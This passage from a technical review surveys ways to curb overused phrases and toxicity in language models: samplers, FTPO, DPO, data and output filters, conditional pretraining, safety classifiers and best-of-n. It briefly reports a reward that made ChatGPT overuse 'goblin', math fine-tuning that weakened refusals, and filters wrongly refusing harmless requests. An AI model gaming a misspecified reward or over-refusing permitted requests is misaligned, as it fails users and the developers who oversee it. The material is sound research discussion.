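3. When it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the phrase and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a ban strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again from the adjusted probabilities, using min-p to exclude implausible tokens. If the same token comes up again, the program lets it stand and ignores that violation from then on.

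At s = 1 the multiplier is one ten-billionth, effectively a hard ban. Lower values give a soft ban that allows a phrase when the model has no good alternative. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is then about 5 percent as likely as "Tapestry", which is below the min-p threshold of 10 percent, so "Tapestry" remains the only option.

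The outcome depends heavily on the strength s. At s = 0.23, "Mural" would pass the threshold, and at s = 0.4, "Mural" would be five times as likely as "Tapestry". Paech and colleagues nevertheless found 0.4 the best compromise in a test where prompts asked for a listed phrase. At that strength, the sampler removed about 90 percent of listed phrases from ordinary stories and still allowed them on request. An explicit request probably gives the phrase a much higher initial probability than "Tapestry" has in the example.

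When a listed phrase appears, going back a few words and resampling takes much less computation than rejecting the whole story. If stories contain five listed phrases on average, scattered independently, only 0.7 percent contain none, and a filter on whole stories would have to generate about 148 stories for each one it accepted. With large lists, the sampler can backtrack hundreds of times in one output, so such a filter would almost never accept a story. Backtracking changes the output distribution, as token-level filtering generally does, because the sampler keeps the words that led up to the phrase.

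Even so, the sampler is slow. It reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 69 percent with 1,000 patterns and 96 percent with 8,000, so outputs took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since most users would need far fewer patterns and a better-integrated program would waste less work.

### How DPO works and where it goes wrong

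The slowdown is a reason to train the model to avoid the phrases. One method is DPO, which Wang and colleagues used against loops. Its loss for a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ follows from the reward-tilted distribution p\*. Solving its formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(p\*(y)/p(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. DPO treats the model in training, q, as if it were already p\*, and adjusts it until the rewards it implies fit the preferences. In the form that *WavAlign* (2026) gives, with β for the scale, the loss for one pair is

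−log σ(β · Δ), where Δ = log(q(y⁺)/q(y⁻)) − log(p(y⁺)/p(y⁻))

and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples.

The loss depends only on the preferred text's probability relative to the rejected text's. As *TAB-PO* (2026) points out, this doesn't prevent the probability of a preferred token from falling. Suppose the rejected token falls from 60 to 1 percent and the preferred one from 10 to 5 percent. Then Δ is 3.4 and the loss improves, although the preferred token is half as likely as before and the combined probability of all other tokens has risen from 30 to 94 percent. With β = 0.1, the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.54, so training keeps increasing the preferred token's probability relative to the rejected one's.

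### Training on the sampler's corrections

Paech and colleagues designed final token preference optimisation (FTPO) to make the same correction with less damage. Each training example contains an unfinished response, one rejected token and several chosen tokens. In the paper's illustration, the response stops after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

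The sampler produces these training examples. Each time it backtracks, it identifies the token that started a listed phrase and the alternatives that pass min-p, so nobody has to write or rate any texts. Each rejection applies to a particular context, whereas a token ban applies everywhere.

Write y[i] for the model's raw score for token i, r for the rejected token, and Δ_c = y[c] − y[r] for the lead of a chosen token c. The preference loss is

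L_pref = Σ w_c · log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c,

where w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the default margin m = 2, a chosen token drops out of the loss once it is 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. If three chosen tokens have leads of −3, 1 and 2.5, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, so training concentrates on the first.

Two further terms keep the scores near those of the original model, y_ref:

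- L_target averages max(|y − y_ref| − 0.5, 0)² over the chosen and rejected tokens, which can therefore move by half a point without penalty.
- L_other averages (y − y_ref)² over the rest of the vocabulary.

The published configuration uses a total loss of L_pref + 0.05 · L_target + 0.4 · L_other, so the penalty is light on the tokens whose probabilities need to change and much heavier on the others.

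These terms act on raw scores because a KL penalty would disturb unrelated tokens. Suppose "Elara" has a probability of 60 percent and training lowers only its score, by 4. Its probability falls to 2.7 percent, and that of every other token rises 2.4-fold. L_other is zero because the other scores haven't changed. A KL penalty would penalize the higher probabilities for differing from the original model's and push the unrelated scores down. Anchoring the scores also preserves the relative odds among unrelated tokens, as an output filter would.

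Weakening the safeguards reduced writing quality in a test on Gemma. With the default settings, the rejected token's score fell by 3.9 on average and quality stayed at 68 out of 100. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which effectively disables it, reduced quality to 20, and the model repeated single words. Removing L_target reduced quality to 40. Making L_target eight times as strong preserved quality, but training then removed only 56 percent of the listed phrases instead of 85 percent.

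### Four methods, three lists

The main experiment compared the sampler, token bans, and two training methods, FTPO and DPO, on Gemma 3 12B. Both training methods used the same examples. GPT-5 scored the writing quality of 1,000 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored a separate set of stories of about 30,000 tokens. The lexical diversity score combines several measures of vocabulary and is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

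| Method | Patterns | Removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 88.8% | 59.0% |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 87.6% | 55.9% |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 88.0% | 56.5% |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 88.9% | 59.2% |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 84.7% | 54.1% |
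| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 86.1% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 86.4% | 57.1% |

At full strength, the sampler removed every pattern on all three lists, and writing quality was slightly higher than the original model's. Token bans reduced quality sharply, to 28 with 8,000 patterns, and Paech and colleagues consider them unusable at 2,000 patterns or more. They report GSM8K and MMLU scores only for the trained models.

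FTPO beats DPO in every column for every list, with the same training examples and no extra work at generation time. Part of that gap comes from setting β to 0.1 for DPO. In a test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1.0 kept DPO's quality loss below 1 percent, but DPO then removed only 75 percent of the listed phrases, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. FTPO therefore still beats DPO at this gentler setting, though by less than in the table.

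With 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered scores by three points on MMLU and nearly four on the long stories. Neither drop appeared with 8,000 patterns, so noise or details of the training run may explain the drops better than the number of phrases removed.

Token bans need no training and avoid the sampler's slowdown, but with lists of this size their output is too poor, so the practical choice is between the sampler and FTPO. The sampler's lead in suppression comes from the hard ban, which blocks a phrase even when the user asks for it. At the soft setting of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 percent, much the same as FTPO, and still ran more slowly. Its remaining advantage is that a developer can change the list or the strength for each request.

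FTPO quickly makes up the time spent generating its training data. The pipeline writes 2,000 stories normally and another 2,000 with the sampler. If the sampler takes k times as long as normal generation, this takes as long as writing 2,000 · (1 + k) ordinary stories. Each later story written with the fine-tuned model instead of the sampler saves the time of k − 1 ordinary stories. The time saved would match the time spent after about 3,800 stories at k = 3.2 and 2,200 at k = 25, not counting the fine-tuning, which the configuration limits to 12,000 examples.

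A developer could also run the sampler on the FTPO model. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO leaves 17 percent of the listed phrases. If the delay is proportional to the number of backtracks, the sampler would slow generation about 5-fold instead of 25-fold.

Neither method is designed to match the human rate. Removing 92 percent of a word's occurrences brings it slightly below the human rate if the model uses it ten times too often, but leaves it at 80 times the human rate if the model uses it a thousand times too often. A hard ban removes every word on its list, regardless of how overused it is, and the list may include ordinary words such as "nodded" and "whispered".

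### Limits of the evidence

Most of these results come from one 12-billion-parameter model. FTPO worked about as well on Mistral Small, where it removed 89 percent of 1,000 patterns and quality rose slightly. Training damaged Llama 3.3 70B more easily, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer to avoid repetition and other problems, and FTPO removed 66 percent.

Language models also did all the quality scoring. GPT-5's instructions cover spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, so the scores probably detect the breakdown that DPO and token bans caused. They are weaker evidence that readers would enjoy the FTPO stories as much as the originals. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) notes that earlier studies found models close to chance at judging writing and unreliable at spotting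 slop.

### Whether new phrases replace the old ones

The suppression rate counts only listed phrases, so it would miss any new habits that replaced them. Paech and colleagues note in their configuration file that further rounds catch slop that emerges after the first bans, but the file adds no newly found patterns in those rounds. When they recalculated the overused phrases of the FTPO version of Gemma, its profile was closer to those of human authors than any other model's was, which suggests that replacement was limited.

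Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested replacement directly, using the names of characters. They generated about 200 stories for each combination of model and method, and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

SR = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where c_i is the number of characters with name i and N is the total. For Gemma 3 27B this was 9.1 percent, and for a version trained with FTPO it was 4.4 percent. Training therefore removed about half of the concentration, in a larger model and on a different writing task.

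They conclude that new names become common in the FTPO model as the old ones disappear. Their clearest example is Fitzwilliam, which occurred 51 times, but only when the prompt also banned the model's 20 most common names. Without that ban, the most common name was Tiber, which occurred 47 times, down from 68 in the original model, where it was also the most common. This looks more like incomplete removal of an old name than replacement by a new one.

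The evidence of replacement is clearer for prompt bans. Across 19 models, listing 20 forbidden names cut the part of SR due to already common names from 7.0 to 0.2 percent and raised the part due to other names from 0.2 to 1.4 percent. The increase offset less than a fifth of the reduction. But the replacements were often invented names, and the share of characters in English stories with a real first name fell from 52 to 20 percent. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help at all.

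Their own method, *speculative naming*, counts how often each name is used across stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program rejects any set containing a name that already accounts for 2 percent or more of the characters, either in the model's earlier stories or in the current run. If no set passes, the program takes the least overused one. Average SR fell from 7.3 to 0.4 percent, and the share of real names in English stayed at 44 percent. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens. Without the counter, SR still fell to 0.8 percent, so most of the reduction came from the placeholders and multiple proposals.

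For plain Gemma 3 27B, speculative naming reached 0.4 percent, far below the FTPO version's 4.4 percent. The comparison favours speculative naming, a prompt method, because it drew on names from the same task, whereas FTPO works from a list prepared beforehand. Speculative naming still has a practical advantage over both of Paech's methods because it works with closed models, needing neither the weights nor the token probabilities. But it depends on names being easy to swap, whereas replacing a stock phrase often means rewriting the sentence.

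FTPO's effect on other habits depended on the language. The concentration of stock sentence openings halved in English but stayed the same in Spanish.

### An earlier comparison in translation

A ban on a word can also fail because the model produces another form of it. Jon and colleagues found this problem when they compared decoding methods with a training method. The decoding methods either removed partial translations containing a banned word from the beam search or subtracted a penalty from the word's score. The training method appended a list of banned words to each source sentence, so the model learned to avoid the words on whatever list it received. Users could then change the list without retraining the model, which FTPO does not allow.

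The better approach depended on the task. In paraphrasing, where the aim was to translate the same sentence differently, a penalty that let through 73 percent of the banned words lowered BLEU from 46.5 to 46.0. The trained model let through 76 percent but scored 44.1.

In the second task, the program banned only words that were missing from a human reference translation. Training raised BLEU from 46.5 to 53.4, compared with 49.6 for the best decoding result. But the banned list contained information about the reference, and training used lists made the same way, so the model could learn that a word not on the list was probably correct. This may explain why BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference, rose so much while COMET fell slightly.

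On a standard news test, only 9 percent of the banned words appeared in the trained model's translations in their exact form, but 34 percent appeared if other inflections are included. Training on word stems raised the share including inflections to 39 percent. It narrowed the gap between the two figures, but only because more exact matches appeared. The Antislop sampler can also miss inflections because it matches whole strings, so a ban on "flickered" doesn't cover "flickering" unless the list contains both.

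### Removing the reward that caused the habit

FTPO adds a training stage to undo a habit that earlier training created. If developers know the cause, they can change the original objective instead. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the overuse of "not X but Y" mainly to training text and to reinforcement learning from human ratings, but this is an inference that the paper doesn't test directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a different habit to a specific reward.

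ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. A reward meant to encourage this personality had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The words then spread to responses without the personality, and model-written examples containing them entered the training data for later models.

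OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data for creature words. It had to check the words individually, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI could add that instruction to a finished model, while the corrected reward and data could only help models it trained afterwards.

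## Reducing toxic text

No list of phrases captures toxicity, so a program can't search for it as it can for "goblin" or "barely above a whisper". People can insult someone in polite words, and words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in harmless sentences as well as hateful ones. Researchers therefore use classifiers that estimate the probability that a text is toxic. For years the usual choice was Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives this probability as a score between 0 and 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

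A toxicity classifier can filter training data, filter outputs, supply a reward for training, or measure the results. Several studies used the same classifier both to reduce toxicity and to measure the results. The method can then pick up the classifier's mistakes, and the test won't reveal them.

### Word lists, steering and further training

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt, which the model continued 25 times by up to 20 tokens. About 22 percent of the prompts were toxic. The main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. This is a demanding test. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48 percent of the non-toxic prompts, but a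 2.6 percent chance of toxicity in each continuation would be enough to give that result.

Three of the methods did not change the model's weights. A word filter set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. Vocabulary shifting raised the scores of tokens associated with non-toxic text. PPLM used a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations as it generated text.

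The other two methods trained GPT-2 further. The first used only non-toxic web documents. The second put a toxic or non-toxic label before each document, and the model then wrote its continuations after a non-toxic label.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% | 33% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% | 27% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 80% | 39% | 31% |
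| Further training with labels | 84% | 44% | 26% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% | 9% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% | 5% |

PPLM has the lowest figure in every column, but it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, which may have lowered its figures, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a toxic text. Further training on non-toxic text came fairly close to PPLM's figures and didn't slow generation.

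### An output filter against data filters

None of these methods checked a finished text and drew again if it was toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested a filter that does. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and compared PPLM with two kinds of filter:

- The data filters removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 or 22 percent of the documents.
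- The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the least toxic of the four.

The table uses the same measure as before.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Data filter, 85% kept | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Data filter, 57% kept | 56% | 20% | 11% |
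| Data filter, 22% kept | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Output filter and strictest data filter | 8% | 1% | 1% |

The output filter beat every data filter in every column, even though the data filters had the advantage of using Perspective scores, which the test also used. The output filter used a separate classifier.

The strictest data filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss was about the same as an unfiltered model less than a third its size (417 million parameters). Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. But human raters saw little difference between the methods in how grammatical or comprehensible the continuations were.

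The output filter required extra computation only at generation time, when it drew up to four texts and scored each with a classifier. This version can still return a toxic text, because it returns one even when all four fail. Combining it with the strictest data filter reduced the figure for toxic prompts from 31 to 8 percent, but this means using the weaker language model that results from data filtering.

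### When most alarms are false

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. On average, methods with lower toxicity scores from the automatic classifier also got lower toxicity ratings from people. But among continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30 percent contained the word "gay."

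Gehman and colleagues had found a smaller discrepancy. Their judgments matched Perspective's on 88 percent of sampled web documents but on 80 percent of sampled GPT-2 texts. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since the agreement score among Welbl's raters was only 0.49 out of 1.

When training makes toxic outputs rarer, a larger share of a filter's alarms are false, which explains much of the rise in false positives. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is toxic, and a filter blocks 95 percent of toxic outputs and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it blocks 95 of the 100 toxic ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about ten harmless outputs for each toxic one. If better training then reduces the toxic share to 1 in 10,000, the filter blocks an average of 9.5 toxic outputs and still about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless outputs for each toxic one.

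How much false alarms matter depends on what the program does when the filter flags an answer. If it replaces the answer with a new one, the program in the first example generates only about 1.1 percent more answers, and users rarely notice. If it refuses to answer, 999 people lose a harmless answer so that 95 others don't see a toxic one.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements exactly, because Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for how researchers measure toxicity.

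### Text about and by marginalised groups

False positives do more harm when they are concentrated in text about particular subjects or by particular people. Toxicity classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities and text in African-American English. A data filter built on such a classifier removes harmless text of both kinds, so the model learns less about those identities and that dialect.

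Welbl and colleagues measured this by comparing the losses of filtered and unfiltered models on the same text. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for those in white-aligned English, widening a gap that was already large. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had reported a similar difference between the dialects.

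Automatic scores also differed from human ratings when the researchers used tweets to prompt the model with the strictest data filter. The classifier flagged a toxic continuation for 22 percent of the tweets in African-American English and 14 percent of those in white-aligned English, while human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both.

An output filter can have the same bias, and the loss is a poor way to detect it. A variant of Welbl's output filter raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 on text about the groups. But if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −log(ε)/n per token. If a filter rejects three quarters of all texts that mention women, the loss on a 100-token text about a woman rises by at most log(4)/100, or 0.014 nats per token, even though such texts may have become nearly four times rarer.

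Both kinds of filter can therefore reduce coverage of these groups, though the output filter is easier to repair.

### Building preferences into pretraining

A data filter discards text that a model could have learned from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for objectives that let a model learn from unwanted text without imitating it. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. For each task, an automatic scorer gave every sentence or line of code a reward R. They compared ordinary maximum likelihood with five objectives:

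- *Data filtering* drops documents whose average reward is below a threshold and repeats the remaining ones to fill the same token budget.
- *Conditional training* puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on its reward, and otherwise uses the ordinary loss. To generate text, the model starts from a "good" marker.
- *Unlikelihood training* uses the ordinary loss on good sentences and applies the unlikelihood loss to every token of the bad ones.
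- *Reward-weighted regression* multiplies the log probability of each sentence by exp(R/β), so that bad sentences count for less.
- *Advantage-weighted regression* replaces R with R − V, where V is the reward the model predicts at that point, so a sentence counts for more when it is better than expected.

Conditional training aims to make the model follow a "good" marker with sentences from the ordinary distribution, restricted to those whose reward passes a threshold. An output filter that redraws rejected sentences is meant to produce the same distribution, but it does the extra computation each time the model generates text, while conditional training does it in advance, during training.

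Reward-weighted regression instead trains the model toward the reward-tilted distribution. For toxicity, the reward R ranges from −1 for a certainly toxic sentence to 0 for a harmless one. With β = 1, the toxic sentence would still get 37 percent as much weight as the harmless one, and no term in the objective directly lowers its probability.

Korbak and colleagues plotted each model's average misalignment score, which is the negative of the reward, against its KL divergence from GPT-3, a rough measure of lost capability. Conditional training was the only method on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks (toxicity, personal information and code style), meaning that no other method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. On toxicity, it reduced the misalignment score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and did best of the five objectives on both measures. Data filtering had the lowest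 misalignment score on code style, but it lost more capability than any other method on code style and personal information. The two reward-weighted methods had barely lower misalignment scores than maximum likelihood and were clearly less capable.

Conditional training did best, with two exceptions. Unlikelihood training produced the least toxic replies to prompts that another model had written to provoke offensive text. Data filtering did better than conditional training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where it matched maximum likelihood when the model had 100 attempts per problem.

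The diversity of outputs changed only slightly. Conditional training and, to a lesser extent, data filtering made outputs a little less varied but hardly more repetitive. With the other three methods, outputs were as varied as with maximum likelihood training but repeated words slightly more often.

Using a preference objective from the start of training also worked better than switching to one later. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013. Models that began with maximum likelihood reached 0.0018 at best when they switched to a preference objective halfway through, and 0.0023 when they switched for the last tenth of training.

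However, the study didn't include an output filter, so it can't show that conditional training works better than filtering. This is a serious omission, because a filter would have needed little extra compute in this experiment. The ordinary model's average toxicity score was 0.0141, so at most 2.8 percent of its outputs could have scored above 0.5. A filter that redrew those outputs would have needed no more than 1.03 draws per accepted text on average. Whether the remaining outputs would have matched conditional training's average of 0.0011 depends on how the scores were distributed. Conditional training used the same classifier, Detoxify, that measured the results, and a filter could have used it too.

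### Models that have seen toxic text

Filtering toxic text out of the training data also makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered data generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxicity is easier to control in a model that can recognise it. A network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so a rare concept shares a direction with unrelated ones, and suppressing it disturbs them too. Training on more toxic text should give toxicity a more distinct direction.

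They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean C4 text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Then they applied several methods of reducing toxicity, including *activation steering*, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during generation without changing the weights. The table shows average toxicity on two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

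| Pretraining data | Control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt asking for respectful text | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
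| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering or DPO, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it had a lower loss and was less toxic on both RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen than the clean model with medium steering. DPO, which changes the weights, also worked better on the model trained on 4chan data. On that model, DPO gave a lower loss than medium steering and slightly less toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but over three times as much toxicity on ToxiGen.

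Steering worked best when around 10 percent of the training text came from 4chan. Li and colleagues chose that mixture after seeing ToxiGen results, so their figures on that benchmark may be slightly optimistic. The models are also small, and they are more toxic when used without steering.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, reached a related conclusion about harmful requests, a broader problem than toxic language. After ordinary safety training, all of their 1.7-billion-parameter models refused nearly every harmful request. Fine-tuning the models on mathematics problems then weakened the refusals. A model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8 percent.

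Rewriting harmful documents worked better than deleting them. Adding versions that explained the dangers reduced compliance with harmful requests to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses such requests reduced it to 25.1 percent, and adding educational texts about why the requests are harmful reduced it to 20.0 percent.

Data filters work better against unwanted knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, and contrasted this with the weaker results for toxicity. This is probably because a model needs specialised facts to explain a dangerous procedure but can form an insult from ordinary words.

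Developers still filter data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining. The developers then trained a separate safety model from the same base and used distillation to combine its behaviour with that of a more capable model.

### Training that depends on decoding

Maini and colleagues achieved their best result by combining training and decoding. During pretraining, they inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful documents, so the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, is a beam search that checks how likely the tag is to follow each candidate text. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability and keeps the most probable of the rest. With the tags and SafeBeam, the model complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests. The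 compliance rate was about 30 percent when they added the tags only during fine-tuning.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect on harmless requests. Its introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects showed no increase.

The best training schedule can also depend on how the model will generate text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the same rewritten data entered training. Before any post-training, the model was safest under ordinary sampling when the first 20 or 60 percent of its training tokens were safe text only, and least safe when all of them were. With SafeBeam, it was safest when the rewritten and tagged data was included from the start.

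*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared training and decoding more directly. It estimated how much each training example contributed to toxic output. Removing the most influential 10 percent of examples reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. Removing half reduced it by a third but worsened perplexity by 21 percent.

They then kept the data and penalised about 2 percent of its tokens, minimising

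−Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ · Σ log p(toxic tokens).

The second term falls without limit as a toxic token's probability approaches zero. But the unlikelihood loss levels off at zero, so it stops lowering a token's probability once the token is rare. This difference may be why the new penalty worked best when applied to such a small share of tokens.

At best, this training reduced toxicity to a tenth of the ordinary model's and a third of that of models with DPO or RAD, a decoding method that uses a reward model to reweight the most likely next tokens. RAD slows down every output, while the new objective adds almost no computation to each training step. Finding the toxic tokens in a billion-token collection took a small model 7.5 GPU-hours. The largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters. The study used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples and to score the outputs, so human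 readers might see a smaller advantage.

*UniDetox* (2025) also found that fine-tuning reduced toxicity more than the decoding methods it tested. The fine-tuning used a short synthetic text made with GPT-2 XL, and the result held for three models of about seven billion parameters. Prompting the models to write safe text barely reduced toxicity and made their outputs much less varied.

A more compute-intensive approach uses reinforcement learning during pretraining, with an existing model judging each continuation. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that this improved safety by 18.5 percent relative to standard pretraining, and improved factual accuracy and overall quality.

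### What a deployed filter costs

The main drawbacks of a toxicity filter, as with other filters, are extra computation and wrongful refusals. Anthropic has published figures on both for filters it uses with Claude. Those filters target dangerous information, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, rather than toxic text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced that version, describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant.

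*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) based its compute estimate on a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Much of the computation therefore probably went into reading long inputs.

The second version works in two stages. A simple classifier screens every exchange using activations that Claude computes anyway, then sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without causing refusals, and the second stage seldom runs. If the second stage used 40 percent as much computation as Claude itself but ran on 2 percent of exchanges, it would add only 0.8 percent to the total computation.

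The new system adds about 1 percent to computing costs. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. If recall stayed at 95 percent, a false positive rate this low would reduce the number of harmless outputs blocked in the base-rate example from 999 to 50, about half the number of toxic outputs blocked. Some determined users will still get around any filter.

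Because this filter uses so little computation, replacing it with training would save little. If the filter adds 1 percent to the computation for each response, and retraining uses as much computation as a million responses, removing the filter would offset the retraining only after 100 million responses. The retrained model would also have to be safe enough to run without the filter.

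## Choosing the best of n answers or training on the same reward

For qualities that come in degrees, such as helpfulness, developers usually have a reward model instead of a filter, and they can use it in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Both methods use the same reward, so any difference in results comes from how the developer uses it.

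### Win rate and KL divergence

Researchers usually compare the two methods by their win rate and their KL divergence from the reference model. The win rate is the chance that an answer scores higher than a single answer sampled from the reference model, with ties counting as half. The KL divergence roughly measures how much the model's other behaviour has changed.

For best-of-n, both measures follow from an answer's rank u, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, and the probability of that is uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u by n · u^(n−1).

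The win rate is the average rank of the chosen answer, which is n/(n + 1). More simply, each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, and n of them belong to best-of-n.

The KL divergence is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) over the chosen answers. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Both formulas assume that the draws are independent, that no two answers tie, and that each answer is so unlikely that the n draws almost never repeat one.

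When the last assumption fails, both formulas are too high. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that they are upper bounds, although many papers had treated the KL formula as exact. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. However large n is, best-of-n can do no better than always return the better answer, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a win rate of 75 percent. For n = 64, the formulas give 3.17 nats and 98.5 percent.

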